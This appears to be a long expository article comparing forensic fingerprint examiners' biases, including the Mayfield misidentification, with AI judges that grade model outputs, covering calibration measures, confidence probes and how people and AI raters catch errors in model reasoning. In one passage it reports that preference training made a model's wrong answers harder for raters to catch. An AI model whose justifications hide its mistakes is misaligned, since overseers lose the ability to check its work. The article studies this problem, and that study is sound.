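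A reader would not have recognized that one false identification from the examiner's marks. The examiner had marked 14 matching minutiae, a normal number for a correct identification, though more than anyone else marked on prints from different fingers. Several other examiners also marked apparent matches on this pair, but none declared an identification.

The counts also suggest that the verdict influences the marks. Many countries require a minimum number of matching minutiae, often 12. The ten examiners who followed a 12-minutia rule were much more likely to mark 12 than 11. Examiners without such a rule were much more likely to mark seven than six, and most examiners switched from "inconclusive" to an identification at about seven. Nothing about the prints would produce such jumps. Ulery and colleagues suggest that examiners may form an early opinion that affects how hard they look, or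 may add marks afterwards to document their decision.

A mark that an examiner adds afterwards can still be real. But although the 12-minutia rule should make identifications harder, the ten examiners who followed it identified 69% of same-finger pairs, compared with 62% for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. They marked more minutiae rather than making fewer identifications. Ten people is a small group, but the result suggests that requiring an AI judge to list more faults may not make it stricter.

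### The Mayfield case

In its best-known fingerprint error, the FBI supported a wrong identification with a long list of reasons. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people, and Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched a database covering more than 47 million people, and an examiner concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police traced the print to another man.

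The first examiner had charted 15 matching minutiae. Investigators for the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* later checked them against the true source's prints. Five didn't exist. The other ten were real, but the examiner had identified the type of only three correctly, often mistaking a ridge that split for one that ended.

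The examiner had coded seven minutiae in the blurred print for the database search before seeing Mayfield's print. After seeing it, the examiner changed the type or position of five of them to fit Mayfield's better, and four of those five had been right the first time. The report calls this circular reasoning, because the examiner used Mayfield's clear print to decide what the blurred one showed. Anyone who compared the two sets of codes could have noticed the changes without knowing who had left the print.

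The FBI examiners also relied on finer details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, but none of these matched the true source. One reviewer found a pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", although most of Mayfield's own known prints don't show them. The examiners had an explanation for each difference they remembered noticing, such as a second touch for one mismatched area. The Office of the Inspector General considered each explanation plausible on its own but thought there were too many to accept together.

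Removing the five imaginary minutiae left ten, and examiners who find ten matching minutiae usually declare an identification, so counting the remaining ones would not have exposed the error. Ten such similarities between different people's fingers are extremely rare, but a database search picks out the closest matches among millions of people, which makes it unusually likely to find misleading ones. The five imaginary minutiae mattered mainly because they showed that the examiner was seeing features of one print in the other that were not there, which also cast doubt on the remaining ten.

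### When context changes the verdict

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the Mayfield case to test whether a misleading story could change an expert's verdict. They recruited five experts, averaging 17 years' experience, who agreed to being tested without their knowledge at some point in the next year. A colleague then gave each expert a pair of prints that the expert had matched in a real investigation about five years earlier. The colleague said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case and asked the expert to ignore this background.

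Only one expert declared a match again. Three declared a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. Two other experienced experts, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed that all five pairs were matches, so the three non-matches were almost certainly errors.

Dror and colleagues' study had no control group, and examiners sometimes change their minds without any misleading story. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated 89.1% of their identifications. At that rate, the chance of four or more changes among five experts would be less than one in a thousand. Most of the changed verdicts in the retest were moves to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite conclusion. The longer gap between judgments in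 Dror's study may have contributed, but the story probably explains most of the effect, although few examiners will ever hear such a strong hint.

In a larger experiment, seeing conclusions attributed to another examiner had a safer effect, making experts more reluctant to declare an identification. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, asked 43 experts to judge the same six comparisons. Sixteen saw conclusions attributed to an internationally known expert, 12 saw conclusions attributed to an ordinary trained examiner, and 15 saw none. The experts who saw conclusions made four errors, compared with 46 among medical students given the same kind of information. The whole experiment included 86 students, so the difference in error rates is smaller than these totals suggest.

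An examiner can be influenced and still be right. Switching from an identification to "inconclusive" is more cautious, and it may be sensible if the print is poor. Following a colleague's verdict can even make an examiner more accurate, because the colleague is usually right.

Other people then treat the second verdict as independent, so a court that hears two examiners agree may in effect count the first one's opinion twice. Other evidence in the case can be counted twice in the same way. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* considers examiners who require less fingerprint evidence when the rest of the case looks strong. They usually know the rest of the case only from police and prosecutors, and lowering their standard puts innocent suspects at greater risk. The paper recommends that examiners who do this at least disclose it.

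Examiners may not notice the influence. In 2017, Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 403 forensic examiners, few of whom thought that bias affected their own judgments. In the 2011 black-box study, about 65% of participants were unaware of having wrongly excluded a print since their training, yet 85% did so during the test. Asking people to ignore the context is therefore unlikely to be enough, and it didn't work for four of Dror and colleagues' five experts.

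### Controlling what examiners see

Laboratories can instead control what an examiner sees and when. NIST's *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines one such procedure as an order of examination designed to minimize the risk of bias. For fingerprints, this means studying the unclear print before the clear one. The FBI adopted similar rules after the Mayfield case:

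1. The examiner marks the crime-scene print on a photograph, notes any distortion, and only then looks at a known print.
2. If the known print draws attention to a new feature in the crime-scene print, the examiner records that feature on a second photograph and leaves the first unchanged.
3. The examiner needs physical evidence to explain away a difference. For example, misaligned ridges can support the claim that a finger touched the surface twice.
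4. The examiner gives a verdict and keeps enough documentation for someone else to evaluate it.

These rules still allow an examiner to reinterpret a print, but a reviewer can see what changed. The same principle applies to AI judges that lock their notes before scoring.

Examiners can keep the same record on a single image by using a color code. In the GYRO system, which Langenburg and Champod proposed in 2011, examiners use green, yellow or red to show how certain they are of each feature during analysis. They use orange for features they notice only after seeing the known print. An identification that depends mostly on orange features deserves a closer look, though those features aren't necessarily false.

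Laboratories can also withhold information that is irrelevant to the print. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, recommend telling examiners what surface the print came from and how a technician made it visible, but not the suspect's criminal history or alibi. They also warn that a casual remark from the first examiner, such as calling the case an easy identification, can sway a second examiner.

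Ordinary verification at the FBI carries that risk because the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. The head of one FBI fingerprint unit told the Office of the Inspector General that in several years, with thousands of identifications, examiners and verifiers had never had a disagreement to settle. This could mean that the first examiners were very careful, or that the verifiers rarely challenged them.

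In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know the first examiner's verdict. The FBI now uses it in the riskiest cases, such as those with only one crime-scene print. The black-box studies suggest that it would catch most false identifications, because no two examiners in either study made the same one.

Wrong exclusions are harder to catch. In the 2025 study, other examiners repeated 15% of them. The 2011 study estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair 0.85% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 0.56%, the square of the 7.5% rate for a single examiner. Some pairs therefore mislead more than one examiner, and a second opinion helps less with those.

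It isn't clear whether blind verification would have prevented the Mayfield error. The Office of the Inspector General didn't find enough evidence to blame the FBI's verification procedure, partly because the court-appointed expert made the same mistake without any pressure from FBI colleagues. But that expert, like everyone else who reviewed the identification and agreed with it, already knew what the first examiner had concluded. The expert later described a moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

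A verifier who receives only cases where the first examiner found a match can guess that verdict. One solution is to mix in other kinds of cases. After the Mayfield error, the FBI announced blind verification with non-matching decoy prints, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

Filler prints extend this idea to the first examination. The examiner receives the suspect's print mixed with several from people who couldn't have left the crime-scene print, and isn't told which is the suspect's. If the examiner picks a filler, the laboratory immediately knows the identification is wrong. Counting these mistakes would give an error rate for real casework, which the black-box studies can't provide. The fillers need to resemble the crime-scene print about as closely as the suspect's print does, or the test will be too easy.

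### How far the comparison with AI judges goes

Examiners and AI judges are most alike in giving reasons that fit their own verdicts. The marks an examiner makes fit that examiner's verdict much better than they fit colleagues' verdicts, and an AI judge's rationale usually supports its verdict even when the verdict is wrong.

But the examiners' error rates are a poor guide to AI judges. Examiners answer one narrow question, and researchers can test them on it with prints whose source is certain. An AI judge may assess proofs, advertisements and résumés, and its accuracy on one of these is weak evidence of its accuracy on the others. Examiners can also decline to decide, as they did for about a third of the pairs from the same finger in the 2025 study. An AI judge that must accept or reject every output would probably make more mistakes than one that can also decline.

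Checking an AI judge's reason can also be more conclusive than checking an examiner's. No single minutia proves an identification, and in a blurred area it may be impossible to tell whether a ridge ends. If an AI judge claims that a program crashes on a particular input, a programmer can run the program on that input, and a crash would prove the judge right.

AI judges are also much easier to test. Dror and colleagues needed archived cases, a five-year gap and secrecy to test five experts once each. A developer can give an AI judge the same output thousands of times, with and without a misleading label, and its earlier answers don't carry over. The developer can also blind the judge completely by deleting an earlier verdict from the input, though this is harder when the judge has tools and can come across the verdict in a file or an email.

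But running the same judge twice is more like retesting one examiner than consulting a second. Examiners repeated about nine in ten of their own identifications, and a model that consistently misses some kind of error is likely to miss it again. No two examiners made the same false identification, but they had different training and worked for different organizations. Before using a second AI model as a blind verifier, a developer should measure how often the two models make the same mistakes.

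## What a judge's stated confidence adds

A judge that gives a bad reason may also report that it is 95% sure of its verdict. How reassuring that should be depends on how often the judge is right when it reports 95%, and on whether the same mistake produced both the confidence and the bad reason.

### Calibration and ranking

A judge is well calibrated if its verdicts are right about as often as its confidence implies. Suppose it reports 95% confidence in 100 verdicts and 80 of them are right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Researchers usually summarize such gaps with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort *n* verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and calculate

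$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number of verdicts in bin *m*, acc(*B*<sub>m</sub>) is the share of them that are right, and conf(*B*<sub>m</sub>) is their average confidence. If the same judge also gives 100 verdicts at 60% confidence and gets 65 right, the gap in that bin is 5 points and the ECE is 10 points.

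A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find which verdicts are the wrong ones.

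AUROC measures this other ability as the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The judge that always reports 80% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A judge that reports 99% for every right verdict and 98% for every wrong one scores 1.0, the maximum, even if most of its verdicts are wrong. A good ranking helps a developer choose which tenth of the verdicts to recheck, but someone deciding whether to act on a single verdict needs good calibration.

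### How overconfident judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: by asking for a number from 0 to 100 along with the verdict, by running the judge ten times and counting how often it gave its most common verdict, and, for eight models, by comparing the token probabilities of the two possible verdicts. The table shows six of the judges, with the ECE in percentage points.

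| Judge | Verdicts right | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

The largest calibration errors are suspicious because Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, when guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The paper doesn't explain this, but a judge may have been counted as right on a pair only if it chose the better answer in both orders, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. The ECE would then compare the judge's confidence in one choice with its success on two, which would make the judge look more overconfident than it is.

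GPT-4.1's stated confidence was too high but still useful. On 38% of the pairs, its confidence was in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, almost certainly the top, since a judge less than 10% sure would choose the other answer. It was right on 83% of those pairs, which means it was right on only about 51% of the rest. A developer who knew this could treat a stated confidence above 90% as a roughly 83% chance of being right, and anything lower as a roughly 50% chance.

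Newer judges seem better calibrated, although the comparison is indirect. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide whether texts were faithful to their sources. With an ordinary prompt, the five newest, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9 to 13 points. But this task was easier than JudgeBench, and a judge that is right more than 80% of the time has less room to be overconfident.

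Hsiao then added a warning that the judge had been consistently overconfident in the past, and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing. The ECE of the five newest models fell to between 3 and 11 points. The warning accounted for nearly all of the drop, and arguing both sides barely changed the ECE on its own. Together, the two additions raised the average of TPR and TNR by 0.7 points for the newer models but lowered it by 1.8 points for the older ones.

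The warning is the same for every output, so it doesn't help the judge identify which verdicts are wrong. It could also make a well-calibrated judge too cautious. A developer can't tell in advance whether the next model will need it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models weren't always better calibrated and that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

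### Token probabilities

Token probabilities cost nothing extra when the provider supplies them, but fewer providers now do. According to Hsiao, Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic and OpenAI also have the restrictions mentioned earlier. A developer also can't assume that token probabilities will agree with the judge's stated confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that one can be well calibrated when the other is not.

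Even where token probabilities are available, they may be a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for its output in JSON, a structured format that software can read. The probability of the verdict token was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases, whether the verdict was right or wrong. This is unsurprising when the rationale comes first. A rationale that ends "so this claim is unsupported" makes "no" almost certain to follow, so the probability mostly reflects how well the verdict fits the rationale.

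The relationship between confidence and correctness can also reverse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied models that answered questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and combined six signals to predict which answers were right. For Qwen3-8B, a higher probability at the answer counted in the answer's favor with thinking mode off, but against it with thinking mode on. This reversal may partly reflect overlap between the signals, since the formula included all six. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no reversal.

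### Agreement over repeated runs

Running a judge several times doesn't require access to its internals, but it takes several times the compute and only works if the runs can differ. In Tian and colleagues' study, using ten runs gave a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than using the judge's stated confidence for nine of the 14 judges. Claude Sonnet 4 was right just as often with either method, but its ECE nearly doubled with ten runs because it usually repeated its mistakes across runs.

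*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 further samples. Written reasoning may make such mistakes more common. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with thinking on. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Agreement between answers was still the best single signal of a right answer in that study, with an AUROC above 0.9 on those problems.

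Repeated runs are also less informative for judges because a verdict often has only two possible values. A model that doesn't know the answer to a mathematics problem may give eight different wrong numbers in eight runs, and the disagreement suggests that it doesn't know. When a judge can only call a proof valid or invalid, all wrong verdicts on that proof are the same, so repeated runs can reveal a mistake only if the judge sometimes gets the verdict right.

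*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that stable verdicts can come from a stable bias. Of the judges the researchers reran, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, 19% of its verdicts changed on MT-Bench and 37% changed on JudgeBench. Repeating the question in the same order would have made those verdicts look certain. Swapping the answers between runs is an easy way to expose this particular bias.

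Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. Tian and colleagues gave several judges' verdicts and explanations to another model, which made the final choice. With Qwen3-235B in that role, 86.3% of verdicts were right and the ECE was 6.4 points, compared with 80.0% and 10.8 points for a majority vote. With GPT-4o, only 49.7% were right and the ECE was 44.1 points. A model that reads the judges' explanations can presumably also be misled by a persuasive false one.

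### Agreement with people, corrected for chance

Developers often base their confidence in a judge on its published rate of agreement with people. This can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90% of outputs are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time without detecting a single fault. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

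Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance, given how often the judge uses each verdict and how often the people do. For the judge that accepts everything, both rates are 90%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, another collection of paired responses.

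Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap between Gemini's raw agreement (84.9%) and its kappa (0.511), can't account for all of it. If the three verdicts on MT-Bench (A, B or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.511 would correspond to raw agreement of about 67% on all the pairs. So roughly half of the gap probably comes from the ties and the other half from chance. Either way, 85% is too high an estimate of how often this judge and people agree across the whole benchmark.

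A judge's performance on one benchmark may also be a poor predictor of its performance on others. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where people chose the answer they preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

### Probes trained to predict mistakes

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to predict whether the judge's verdict was right, whereas the probes described earlier predicted which answer people preferred. Each probe is a linear formula applied to the judge's activations at the last token. Training minimizes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

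On JudgeBench, the probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an ECE of 7.7 points, compared with 14.5 for the judge's stated confidence. The probe's estimates were much closer to the judge's actual accuracy, but they were no better at picking out the wrong verdicts, with an AUROC of 0.581 compared with 0.580 for stated confidence. Across seven judges, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

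The probes' confidence estimates were too low on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.5 points, compared with 3.8 for stated confidence. A judge that nearly always reports high confidence will look well calibrated on an easy benchmark and badly overconfident on a hard one, so a good ECE on easy tasks is weak evidence that its confidence will be well calibrated on other tasks.

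A probe needs access to the judge's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. It also needs verdicts marked right or wrong; Radharapu and colleagues drew on a dataset of about 23,000 comparisons. A developer who updates the judge may have to train a new probe.

### Moving a correction to another task

A developer with some labeled verdicts can also rescale the judge's confidence. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each confidence by a constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, close to the judge's 80% accuracy in the opening example. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.

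*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no correction of this kind changes the AUROC as long as it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence. The least confident verdict, for example, remains the least confident.

They also tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Their audit covered 13 judges and 1,176 transfers between tasks of eight kinds, including mathematics, code and summaries. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct. For the main set of 448 transfers, this table shows how often a correction made the Brier score worse on the new task.

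| Correction | Fitted on | Made confidence worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Another task | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | Another task | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labeled answers from the new task | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labeled answers from the new task | 9% |

The judges in this set were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and each task had only 40 items, so individual transfers are noisy. But correcting the confidence of stronger judges was no safer. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of transfers, because their confidence was better to begin with and the correction had more room to make it worse.

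Afrin and Shihab also tested whether developers could predict the harm from the difference in the share of correct answers between the two tasks. The correlation was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Labeling 16 answers from the new task takes little work, and this evidence suggests it is a better use of labels than estimating that difference.

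### Turning the rationale into a confidence

Qi and colleagues calculate a confidence from the rationale that the judge has already written. Their method, VERDI, suits judges that check a text claim by claim against a source. In their example, a machine-written profile credits a candidate with five years of Python, leadership of a team of 12 and a cloud-computing certificate. The résumé supports the Python and certificate claims but doesn't mention a team, so the judge rejects the profile. VERDI takes three measures from the rationale:

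| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Verdict Alignment | Share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that support its verdict | 1/3 |
| Claim-Level Margin | Share of the claims on the majority side, whether supported or unsupported | 2/3 |
| Evidence Grounding Score | Share of the quoted passages that appear in the source, weighted by length | 2/3 |

The paper gives the alignment in this example as 2/3, but by its own formula it should be 1/3, because only the conclusion about the team supports a rejection. Either value lowers the confidence in a logical verdict, since one invented claim is enough to reject the profile. Low alignment is a better warning sign when a judge accepts a text after finding one of its claims unsupported.

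VERDI combines these measures with four surface features of the rationale: its length and its counts of hedging words, negations and quotations. A logistic regression, a statistical model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, learns how to weight all seven from verdicts that people have labeled. Qi and colleagues tested this combination on news summaries (SummEval), general facts (FEVER) and scientific claims (SciFact). The table shows the AUROC.

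| Judge | Source of confidence | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Token probability | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | VERDI | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | VERDI | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Token probability | 0.373 | 0.494 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | VERDI | 0.681 | 0.699 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Token probability | 0.417 | 0.421 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | VERDI | 0.654 | 0.648 | – |
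| Qwen3.5-27B | Token probability | 0.325 | 0.479 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | VERDI | 0.637 | 0.560 | – |

VERDI scored 0.72 to 0.91 on GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 to 0.80 on GPT-5.4-mini. On the Qwen models, token probabilities scored 0.32 to 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones, though scores near 0.5 are little different from guessing.

The comparison somewhat favors VERDI, which used labeled verdicts to learn the direction of each of its features, while the token probabilities were used without labels. Reversing the token-probability ranking for Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval would change its score from 0.325 to 0.675, which is higher than VERDI's 0.637. A developer would need labels to know to reverse the ranking, but VERDI needs labels too.

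The three measures also contribute less than their prominence in the paper suggests. On the company's own data with GPT-4.1-mini, adding them to the four surface features lowered the score slightly, from 0.843 to 0.832, and the measures alone scored 0.715. On FEVER, adding them to the surface features raised the score from 0.690 to 0.750.

A version of VERDI trained on the company's data scored only 0.517 on SummEval, so a developer will probably need to refit it for each new task. VERDI also did badly on tasks with no separate claims to check. When GPT-4.1-mini checked a text for exaggerated promises, VERDI scored 0.459, while the judge's stated confidence scored 0.735.

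VERDI depends on mistakes leaving some trace in the rationale, and many mistakes leave none. In 59% of the wrong verdicts on FEVER, at least 80% of the judge's intermediate conclusions supported the verdict. The judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from the misreading. This fits the earlier finding that annotators could infer a judge's verdict from its rationale as easily when the verdict was wrong as when it was right.

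### When confidence can offset a bad reason

Suppose a judge rejects a program with 95% confidence, and a programmer finds that the stated fault doesn't exist. If the 95% is well calibrated, the odds that the rejection is correct were 19 to 1 before the programmer's check. If a bad reason is a quarter as likely after a correct rejection as after a mistaken one, as in the GPT-5.5 example, the odds fall to 4.75 to 1, which is still an 83% chance that the rejection is correct.

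Now suppose only 80% of the judge's verdicts at that confidence are right, as in the opening example. The odds that the rejection is right start at 4 to 1 and fall to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. High confidence can therefore offset a bad reason, but the programmer has to start from the judge's measured accuracy at that confidence rather than the number it reports.

Both calculations assume that a bad reason is equally strong evidence at every level of confidence, which is false if the confidence comes from the bad reason. A judge that misreads a definition may find a "fatal" error in a correct proof and report 95% confidence because the error seems clear. If false objections make a judge this confident whether or not the proof has some other fault, then once the objection has failed, high confidence is no further evidence that the rejection is right. In the GPT-5.5 example, the chance that the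 rejection is right would stay at 46%, however confident the judge was.

Most of the methods above can have this problem. When a judge states its confidence after the rationale, or assigns a probability to the verdict token, the false objection is already in its context. Further runs may repeat the misreading, just as judges given an incomplete amendment record would probably rely on it every time. A probe reads activations that the misreading has shaped, although it may have learned in training to detect some signs of error.

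VERDI is most closely tied to the judge's stated reasons because it calculates its confidence from them. An invented quotation already lowers the Evidence Grounding Score, so a reader who lowers the confidence again for that quotation counts it twice. The score stays high when the judge quotes accurately but misunderstands the quotation, so it doesn't account for that mistake.

Confidence is more useful when it comes from a source that a judge's bad reason couldn't have influenced. A second model that judges the output blind, as described earlier, can be that source if the two models rarely make the same mistakes.

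A developer can test whether a judge's confidence is informative by collecting rejections whose stated reasons have failed a check and comparing how often the confident rejections and the others were correct. If 70% of the confident ones were correct and only 40% of the others were, confidence is worth using even after a reason has failed. If the two shares are about equal, the developer should ignore confidence in those cases.

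## How wrong reasons affect the people and models that read them

A bad reason lowers readers' trust in a verdict only if they notice that it is bad. Readers miss many bad reasons, and a false reason they miss can make a wrong verdict look well supported.

### Which mistakes people notice

Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* reported more errors when a model's verdict was wrong, and they noticed some kinds of error much more often than others. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted error, which could be a missing necessary step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers varied its tone with words such as "might" or "without doubt". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated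 their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Skipped step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to think of something that isn't in the text. Some participants may also have thought, reasonably, that the missing step was too obvious to state. Still, omissions were the most common error when the researchers examined six models' reasoning without planting any mistakes in it.

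Suppose people checked GPT-5.5's rejections of proofs with these detection rates. By the earlier formula for unreliable checkers, a reported error would lower the chance that the rejection is right from 78% to 59% if all the bad reasons were contradictions, or to 65% if they were all omissions. A reported error from a perfect checker would lower it to 46%.

Trust in the system correlated more strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) than with reporting an error (−0.45). People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (averages of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who reported the error averaged 1.99. The correlations don't establish causation, because someone who finds an error may then disagree with the verdict, and someone who already disagrees may look harder for errors. Agreement is a fairly sensible basis for trust on a moral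 question with no answer to look up, but a reader who relies on it learns little from the reasons.

Confident wording lowered the rate at which people reported errors to 40.5%, from 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording, while trust stayed about the same. These rates seem to include reports on sound reasoning, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for omissions, which people already tended to miss.

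The format of a model's reasoning also affects how well readers find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted error. Participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% of the time when the model set out a plan first and then carried it out. Yet 26% of participants chose the plan-first format as their favorite, more than chose any other. Participants also raised more false alarms with it, 19.2% compared with 7.7%, but those percentages match 5 and 2 out of 26, so that difference could easily be chance. The gap in finding the faulty step is harder to attribute to chance. Developers who choose a format because readers prefer it could therefore make errors harder to find.

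### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Explanations sometimes help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose questions so that the model was right on six of the ten. Each row below covers 20 people.

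| What people saw | Their accuracy | Agreed when the model was right | Answered correctly when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Two-thirds of the 24-point gain from the model's explanations came from people accepting more of its right answers. People also corrected more of its wrong answers, so the explanations did more than make them agree with the model. Even with the explanations, they failed to correct over half of the model's mistakes.

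The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation did not raise it further (48.8%), but people became more confident. The results may differ because an LSAT explanation refers to a short argument that the reader can reread, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. The visual study also used older models, which may account for some of the difference.

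In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is only four judgments out of 152 in each condition, so the justifications had no clear effect. They helped three small AI raters much more, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when the raters had no room to reason and from 85.0% to 90.8% when they did. Justifications seem most useful to readers who couldn't have worked out the answer alone, but those readers may also be the easiest to mislead.

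Training a model to produce responses that people prefer can make its mistakes harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that AI raters had accepted when they saw only the answer. When the raters also saw justifications from Tulu 3.1 8B, they caught 71.7% of its wrong answers before this training and 60.2% after it. More accurate models also tended to make mistakes that were harder to catch, though their remaining mistakes may have been on harder questions. Rewording the justifications or adding hedges didn't consistently help, but adding information did, such as discrepancies with the model's other attempts or the results of an outside fact-check.

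The study closest to the case of a person reading an AI judge's rationale is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

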